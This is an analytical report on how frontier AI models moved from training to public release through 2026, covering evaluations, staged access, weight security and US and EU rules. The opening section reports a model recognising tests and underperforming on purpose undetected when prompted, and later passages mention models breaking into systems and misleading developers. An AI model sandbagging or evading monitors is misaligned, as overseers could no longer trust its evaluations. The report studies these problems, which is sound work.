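Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In Apollo's tests, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 percent. OpenAI reports that when it removed every replayed task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this filter would miss any task in which a model suspected a test but didn't write that down.

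AISI estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes without writing out its reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to reveal misconduct. OpenAI says it will accept only a limited further decline unless it has new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

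Testers also have little time. AISI couldn't finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra when it worked as an agent. Only 25 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the final rating. An outside examination as long as METR's at Anthropic would alone have taken three times that. More thorough testing could become one of the longer delays before release, especially if each round of fixes required another round of tests.

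These tests have no agreed pass mark. For several of its newest biology tests, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it concedes that choosing them was difficult. Tests of conduct lack even an expert baseline, because no one knows what rate of unauthorized actions is tolerable in a system with hundreds of millions of users. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has asked the leading developers to adopt common thresholds and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI wants the first requirement to be evidence that people can monitor the system well enough. Common thresholds would also keep cautious companies from losing customers to less careful competitors.

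The hardest systems to test are those more capable than their testers. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better tools or more time might bring out more ability. That is manageable when a model performs as well as it can. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, the model did so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that it gave this instruction, and a prompted test doesn't show whether a model is inclined to underperform on its own. Still, a low score from a superintelligent system could mean that it lacked a dangerous ability or had hidden one, and testers might not be able to tell which.

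Some results would remain easy to check, such as whether an attack on a browser works. Judging whether a superintelligent system's new drug or economic plan contained a hidden flaw would be much harder, because the testers would have to understand the work better than the system's users do. OpenAI says it would rather give up building superintelligence than risk losing control of humanity's future. If it kept to that, a finished system could stay unreleased for years because nobody could design a test that would clear it for release, even if the chips to run it were ready.

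## Case histories of staged release from 2019 to 2026

Developers have released models in stages since 2019, though OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was unusual. They have held back a model's weights, one of its abilities or the whole model for between 13 days and about 17 months. These cases are the most direct evidence of how long a superintelligent system might take to reach the public, though companies choose which dates to disclose.

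### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, was the first well-known case. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so in February 2019 it published a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

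OpenAI moved slowly because it couldn't recall the files once people had downloaded them. But the restriction was losing its value, because in August 2019 two researchers outside OpenAI published a similar model of the same size.

In June 2020, OpenAI began letting approved applicants use GPT-3 through a programming interface. It kept the weights private, so it could cut off anyone who misused the model. It ended the waiting list in November 2021. Most leading American developers now also keep the weights of their strongest models private and offer access through an interface.

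GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. OpenAI spent much of those seven months testing the model and training it to refuse harmful requests. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got it on the first day, while developers who wanted to build it into their own products had to join a waiting list.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of its alignment. In April, Anthropic announced the model and gave it to about 50 partners. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it decided not to make the model generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities." The 244-page card was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic announced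 no plan for a commercial release at the time.

Mythos posed a much more concrete danger than GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI had acted on a general precaution in 2019, which was reasonable then but unnecessary in hindsight. Mythos could have given any attacker who could pay for access undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and browser. A temporary restriction makes sense against this danger because the partners can use the model to find and fix the flaws before attackers get anything similar. It would do less against a model that could help design a biological weapon, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in a few months.

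Limiting a release to a few customers doesn't guarantee that only they get access, because a careless contractor or a stolen password at one of them is enough to let an intruder in. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a group on the chat platform Discord got access to Mythos Preview on the first day. The claim needs better support, since Freedom Bunker is a blog that mostly reposts other outlets' work.

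Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on June 9. That was 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview and six to ten weeks after the partners did.

In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, as Tech Trenches quotes him. Counting from February overstates the loss, because Anthropic would have needed some of those months to test any new model and prepare it for customers. The restriction itself probably delayed the release by closer to the six to ten weeks after April.

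### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5, which blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, to the general public. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic considered it too great a hacking risk for public release. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" with the June launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

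The public version lasted three days. The US government was behind the shutdown, which The Next Web dates to June 12. The case for intervening depended on how well the safeguards worked. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without them. If users could easily bypass the safeguards, they would have something close to Mythos 5, and the risk to national security could be large enough to justify intervening. This concern had some basis, since skilled attackers had often bypassed earlier models' safeguards.

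The suspension lasted about 18 days, so Fable 5 returned around June 30. Customers could use it for only about three days of its first three weeks. A company that had moved its work to Fable 5 on launch day would have had to move it back before the end of the week. Suddenly withdrawing a superintelligent system that hospitals or power companies had begun to rely on could do a lot of damage, so officials who expected to intervene would have good reason to do so before the launch.

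Anthropic again released two versions on November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations only.

### Government approval for GPT-5.6

The government's next intervention came before a launch. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). According to Stan, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and hacking seems to have been the main concern.

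OpenAI opened the preview on June 26 and released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. For a few days at the end of June, the public could use neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's.

OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in public. Its statement, quoted in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), mentions partners whose participation "has been shared with the government". Altman's version implies that officials could refuse customers as well as learn who they were, though neither account mentions a customer they turned down.

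The company also objected to making this the usual procedure, because it kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer networks. It agreed to the preview as the quickest way to a wider release, while working with the administration on procedures under an executive order that President Trump had signed earlier that month.

GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship for ten weeks, from the start of its preview to the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The thirteen-day preview took up nearly a fifth of that time.

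Approving customers individually is practical only for a short list. If each approval took an hour, one official would need two and a half working weeks to approve 100 customers and 500 working years to approve a million business customers. A government that insisted on individual approval for a superintelligent system would have to hire a very large staff, approve whole categories of customers at once or keep the list short indefinitely.

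### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, on its own initiative. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking capabilities. It slowed development and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, so employees faced restrictions before the model had any customers. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release.

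On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Some cybersecurity customers got access two days later. Other paying customers were to follow, except those on ChatGPT's cheapest paid plan, and free users got no access, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*. Excluding the free and cheapest plans probably had more to do with the cost of running Astra than with safety, since criminals seeking a hacking tool could pay for a more expensive plan.

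OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after the first warning and two days after the Critical rating. The company had never given a release date, so nobody outside it can calculate how long the launch was delayed. The rating itself added almost no time, because OpenAI had spent August preparing the safeguards that the rating required.

### Google's Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and limited access to it at first. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released from mid-October to November 18, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon. If Argon's wider release was the first of the four, access was restricted for about two weeks.

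Four releases in about five weeks leave little time for a long restricted stage before each one, unless Google runs several of these stages at once. Google may have good reasons to move faster than its competitors, such as a smaller jump in dangerous abilities from one version to the next, or it may be less cautious. The release dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Anthropic's hold on general releases

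In November, Anthropic restricted models that it hadn't yet announced. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out rules he wants Congress to impose on all frontier developers and steps Anthropic has already taken on its own, including a hold on general releases. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which has delayed some launches.

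Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a narrower hold, covering only some frontier models. That fits better with the release of Fable 5.2 earlier that month, unless the hold started afterward. Anthropic has set no date for lifting the hold and published no score that the classifiers must reach, so the company will decide for itself when they are good enough.

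Some coverage confuses the hold with Anthropic's other delay, the postponement of pretraining for a model that doesn't exist yet. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes that postponement, although its headline refers to a release. The hold applies to finished models, which Anthropic will not release to customers until its protection against misuse improves.

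Employees told Mills that unreleased models were hard to control, and better classifiers wouldn't address that concern. A classifier that catches every request for a nerve agent wouldn't stop a model from misleading its developer. Anthropic could therefore meet its stated condition and resume general releases while that problem remained, unless its other safety checks prevented the releases.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep the hold short. Its prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker, and Penn has said that the company "called for pacing, not pausing". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors don't mind the delays,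 because the stock was joining a major set of indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it, according to Tech Trenches.

### How long each stage took

The table puts the cases together. Model 2 is the unreleased Anthropic model that METR identified during its investigation of the company.

| Model | Training finished | First internal use | Restricted release | General release | Known interval |
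|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Smaller versions from February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months from announcement to full release |
| GPT-3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | June 2020 | November 2021 | 17 months restricted |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | March 2023 | 7 months from training to release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not disclosed | February 24, 2026 | April 2026 | None; Fable 5 followed on June 9 | 15 weeks from internal use to Fable 5 |
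| Claude Fable 5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None | June 9, 2026 | Suspended after 3 days, for about 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | June 2026 | None by November 30 | At least 5 months restricted |
| GPT-5.6 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 days restricted |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed | Before August 7, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | From September 2026, most paying customers | 27 days from warning to first customers |
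| Gemini 4 Argon | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | September 30, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | Not disclosed | None | None by early November | At least 3 months since training |

No row has all four dates. Companies announce launches, but they seldom disclose when training finished or when employees started using a model, so most of the intervals leave out these early stages. GPT-5.6 took thirteen days to go from its first partners to the public, but it could have spent months inside OpenAI before that.

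Restrictions that ended in 2026 usually lasted no more than about ten weeks, much less time than those on GPT-2 or GPT-3. Competition is probably the main reason. In 2020, no other company offered anything as good as GPT-3, so a long waiting list did OpenAI little harm. By late 2026, the leading American companies were usually only months apart, and Amodei thought they were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer held back its best model for 17 months, its competitors would release something better long before the 17 months were over.

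On November 4, two months after Astra's launch, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that was 0.6 points behind Astra on one general index, according to Freedom Bunker. This small gap doesn't mean that Kimi is as good as Astra at breaking into computers, the ability that OpenAI restricted. But if open-weight models catch up in hacking just as quickly, restricting Astra's hacking features will have given defenders only a short head start.

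A developer with a superintelligent system might have a much longer lead, particularly if the system was speeding up the developer's research. It could then keep access restricted for a long time, as OpenAI could in 2020. The short intervals of 2026 may reflect how close the competitors were more than how long the safety work took.

The short intervals also apply mainly to versions with some abilities blocked. The public got Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, and Astra without its most advanced hacking features. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date for releasing the full versions to the general public, and the restrictions may well be permanent. A limited version of a superintelligent system might therefore reach the public after a few months, while the full version might never do so.

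An ability is easiest to block when most customers don't need it. An accountant using Fable 5 will rarely need help with a virus or an attack on a browser. A superintelligent system's most valuable work might be in biology, materials or software, where the knowledge used to cure a disease could also be used to cause one. To get the same protection, its developer would have to block much more useful work, or wait to release the system until it could better distinguish harmful requests from useful ones.

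Companies have justified these restrictions almost entirely by the risk of misuse. They rarely mention a lack of computing capacity, but they have little incentive to, since danger makes a model sound more impressive than a chip shortage does. Outsiders suggested that a chip shortage might have been a reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The dates don't show whether it was, because Anthropic rented a large amount of extra capacity during 2026 and by June had both better safeguards and more chips.

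### Models missing from the record

Companies publish dates mainly for models they release, which makes release delays look shorter than they are. Suppose a developer trains ten models and releases eight after two months each and the other two after two years. Someone who studied its releases at the end of the first year would find an average delay of two months. The average over all ten is 6.4 months, and it would be higher if the developer never released the last two.

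It would be a mistake to count Model 2's delay as three months, because the model was still unreleased when METR published its findings. The delay could turn out to last four months or forever. If the employees who want to keep frontier models internal get their way, the strongest systems will have no release dates, while weaker models will continue to reach customers after a few weeks.

The known unreleased models came to light in different ways. OpenAI had already planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so it would have had to explain the model's absence anyway. The public learned of Anthropic's research version of Claude because a mathematician used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and of other unreleased models because they broke into Hugging Face. A model that caused no accident, proved no famous theorem and had no announced launch date could stay inside a company for a year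 without the public knowing. Model 2 was such a model, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic let METR look at its internal data.

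## Company rules and laws on who gets access

After testing a model and getting the machines to serve it, a developer must still decide who may use it and for what. Company rules determine most of this, but a government can overrule them, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026.

Most leading developers use an approach that the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access in 2022. People use the model through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can limit what they do with it and stop them from copying or altering it. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, placed the options for releasing a model on a six-position scale: fully closed, staged release, a hosted website, a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable weights, and fully open. A developer can release versions of one model at different positions, as Anthropic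 did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a Toronto hospital wants GPT-6 Astra to check whether a flaw in the hospital's records software is real. She first needs an account, which usually requires only an email address and a payment card. Since 2025, though, OpenAI has required some API customers to provide a government ID to use certain models.

The company also checks whether it offers its service in her country. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies whose majority owners are in China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever the companies themselves are based. Software then looks up which models and settings her account includes.

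Several safeguards then apply. A classifier screens her request, the model may refuse it, and another classifier can check the answer. A separate monitor tracks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops a task that seems to go beyond what she authorized. Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Even a very accurate classifier stops mostly legitimate requests when malicious ones are rare. Suppose 100 million legitimate requests and 1,000 malicious ones arrive in a day. A classifier that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests but also flags one in a thousand legitimate ones would stop 990 malicious requests and 100,000 legitimate ones. About 99 percent of the requests it stopped would be harmless.

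Usage limits ration scarce chips and also slow down attackers. Someone searching for a jailbreak may need thousands of attempts. Distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Astra's answers, requires a great many of them.

Finally, the company keeps records. OpenAI has normally stored requests to its programming interface for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with exemptions for some approved customers. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers flagged it as a violation. These records matter because an attacker can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces and send each in a new conversation. OpenAI reports that Astra's safeguards are better at connecting conversations than earlier models' were. But a monitor can't connect conversations that nobody has stored, so if the hospital's privacy rules forbid storage,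 OpenAI has to give up part of this protection or turn the hospital away.

The engineer might instead use a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since the hospital may already have a contract with one of them. The cloud company then holds the account and often the records. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its AI service, that the models' developers can't see customers' prompts. In that case, the developer depends on the cloud company to notice abuse. A developer worried about a superintelligent system might therefore not offer it through cloud companies at first, though it would lose the customers who buy only through them.

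### Trusted-access programs

The engineer would probably fail with standard access to Astra, because the safeguards block nearly all work of this kind. OpenAI offers vetted defenders looser settings through Daybreak, its program for security work. The company planned to extend Astra's most advanced hacking features beyond the first testers to other defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

The program follows one that OpenAI began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, in which individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for their whole security team. OpenAI used Daybreak Blue access for the benchmark results it published as evidence of Astra's hacking ability. A Blue account is therefore far more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. In its account of the safeguards, OpenAI doesn't explain who qualifies for Blue, how it verifies them or how long it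 keeps their records, so outsiders can't judge how easily a front company could get in.

Anthropic selects organizations to receive access. Its early-access program for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, started with companies and groups that build or maintain widely used software, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported in June that the program had grown. Partners could reach the model through the big cloud services or directly from Anthropic. Selecting organizations means fewer applications to check, but Anthropic has to rely on each partner to control which employees use the model.

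Both companies depend on software to give each user the right version. An error like Anthropic's 2025 routing fault could send Fable customers' requests to Mythos, which lacks the blocks on high-risk ones.

These programs suit hacking because cyber defense is a fairly small profession, but a superintelligent system could have dangerous abilities in many fields at once. The Toronto hospital might then need separate approvals for software security, work on viruses and toxic drugs. A small company without a compliance department might not bother to apply.

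### Keeping the weights secure

All of these controls stop working once someone else has the weights. If a developer publishes a model, people can train away its refusals and run it without classifiers or logs. Deleting the original or changing the license doesn't remove the copies they have already downloaded. Theft has the same effect, except that only the thieves have the model at first.

In 2024 the research organization RAND published the best-known scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It defines five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop:

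- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- Level 3: criminal groups and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of those states

RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Level 5 is the relevant level for a superintelligent system because it would surely be a top-priority target.

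Developers have since added standards of their own. Under a standard it adopted in May 2025, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold its model weights. This works because the weights are much larger than the text the machines send out. The example model used earlier, with 2 trillion weights, takes up 2 terabytes. At a realistic 14,500 tokens a second and about four bytes per token, a rack sends out 58 kilobytes of text a second. At that rate, a thief would need about 400 days to copy the weights from one rack, but under ten hours if they could take a different piece from each of 1,000 racks. Anthropic's standard also wasn't meant to stop the most sophisticated insiders or state attackers.

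For Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation of its systems and encrypted the checkpoints it saves during training. A large run can produce many checkpoints, each worth stealing. A thief can't use an encrypted checkpoint without the key, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption protects stored copies better than those on serving machines. OpenAI also monitors everything its models do internally, including their reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. RAND designed its levels around human attackers, while OpenAI's measures also guard against the model itself.

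Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers protect their whole development environment from both insiders and outsiders, and give a government agency the details on request. Such strict security could slow deployment, because every additional data center holds another copy of the weights and some of the capacity developers rent belongs to competitors. If only a few sites met the standard for a superintelligent system, a developer that owned or rented millions of accelerators might be able to run the system on only a fraction of them.

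### What the US government can do before a release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before any wider release. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days. Trump dropped an earlier version over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

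The order applies only to models that reach a threshold on a classified benchmark, which the National Security Agency sets in consultation with other officials. The agencies also help choose the trusted partners who get a model first. A developer may refuse to take part, because under section 3 nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing. If it takes part, the 30-day review could overlap with its own testing. OpenAI took 25 days just to get from its first warning about Astra to the final rating, so a parallel review might have added less than a week.

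In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renewed older agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

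Officials finished the detailed rules for the new reviews in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House hadn't published them. They were still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the rules covered and whether a developer could still share a model with other governments.

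Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that if the government helped choose partners, it could use that role against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department issued a compulsory one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that it required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare explained that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could tell which country a customer was in but couldn't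 reliably tell a Canadian in Chicago from an American.

According to Lawfare, the department most likely relied on export rules, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether this covers the use of a model. The department has held that potential access to technology alone isn't a "release" of it, yet in its letter it demanded a license for the models themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. A court might agree with the critics, but a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic complied within hours.

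The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode effectively turned the voluntary review into licensing. That seems largely right, since a developer has good reason to volunteer for a 30-day review if refusing could mean a sudden shutdown. The main difficulty for anyone planning a launch is that the rules are unclear. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who should decide on a shutdown or what evidence should trigger one.

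The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed in September with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, gives the government no new power. The companies promise four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed. The controls apply during both training and deployment, and the companies are to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). But each company picks its own auditor, and there is no common test (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A critical audit could persuade a board to postpone a launch, but the accord does not require it to.

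### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

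New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

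The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and protect the weights. The developer can launch the model without the Commission's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluation, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. An American developer could avoid a dispute by launching later in Europe than elsewhere.

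| Measure | Can it delay or block a release? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Delay of up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Apparently not |
| Commerce Department directive of June 2026 | Yes, though its legal basis is doubtful | Yes, for foreign employees |
| White House Accord | Only if the company itself decides to wait | Yes, through voluntary controls |
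| California's SB 53 | No, but the developer must publish a report | Yes, through risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Yes, through similar reporting duties |
| EU AI Act | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly not, if the model is purely internal |

None of the statutes would let an official stop a developer from using a superintelligent system for its own research. If the developer never sold the system in Europe, the European Commission would have little power over it. California would receive a summary of the risks, possibly months after the developer started using the system.

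### The proposals of November 2026

Amodei wants to close this gap. In June, he compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. Under his November plan, government agencies or licensed outside firms would carry out mandatory tests, and developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Besides the waiting period on AI research, the plan includes evaluators inside each company. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm.

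*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects the rules to protect established companies, which can afford the lawyers. The plan would apply only to frontier developers, so it would exempt most small companies but not a new company trying to join the frontier.

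Other critics think the plan is too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argue that nobody can reliably determine what a model might do in the future. Approving models one at a time could therefore become "a sort of safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which dangerous work continues with official approval, according to Common Dreams. Evaluators' trouble with Astra, which often recognized that it was being tested, supports their argument. But a failed test would still be a good reason to stop a release, even if a pass would prove little.

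Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will support it. He notes that the only federal bill the company had promoted was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring over 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures, but only to define the catastrophic risks that developers must report on. A company spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". Once Congress has a bill, it will be easy to check whether Amodei has kept his promise to make stronger legislation one of his priorities.

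An agency with the power to block releases also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a different plan, in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but couldn't block any, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that this requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release. If Congress instead gave the agency power to block releases but no deadline, a staff shortage would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

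OpenAI proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control, it argues, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves. To decide when a developer had reached one, OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

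perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens)

If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation of a model's IQ. The company has published its progress on the measure to help establish a common standard, despite the competitive disadvantage.

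Perplexity is hard to fake if the text is new, but it could miss much of what makes a system dangerous. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, or working in a group of a thousand agents can make a model far better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Companies would also have to agree on the test text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. OpenAI's statement doesn't name anyone who would enforce the limits. If they remained voluntary, one company that ignored them could put pressure on all the others.

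The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive regulations. Sanders compared the situation to driving toward a cliff, where easing off the gas isn't enough. Of the three proposals, only this one would remove the question of who gets access, because nobody could lawfully have the system. Its supporters don't need to trust a company's tests or expect a regulator to outwit a system smarter than its staff.

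Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that it would forgo large benefits in medicine and science and could let authoritarian states build the technology first. Trump has cited competition with China to argue for lighter rules. An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so how much it reduced the danger would depend on whether other countries followed. The ban also needs a workable definition of superintelligence, which is hard to write without an agreed test. A regulator who waited for clear proof that a system surpassed people would act too late, which is presumably why the bill would also pause development short of that point.

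Congress has so far passed none of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and that their leaders have called for an AI bill but expect little help from the White House. If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

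## Shortage, price and adoption in company accounts and surveys

When a developer is free to release a system, the amount people use it depends on how much computing power the developer can spare, what it charges, and how quickly customers find uses for the system. Companies rarely publish these numbers. The main exception is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October prospectus, which the company amended a week later with unaudited third-quarter results.

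### How Anthropic divides its computing

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion. The company discloses those figures but not how much of its computing went to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated that by subtraction:

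| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | Disclosed |
| Computing and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Disclosed |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | Disclosed |
| Serving free users, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Estimate |

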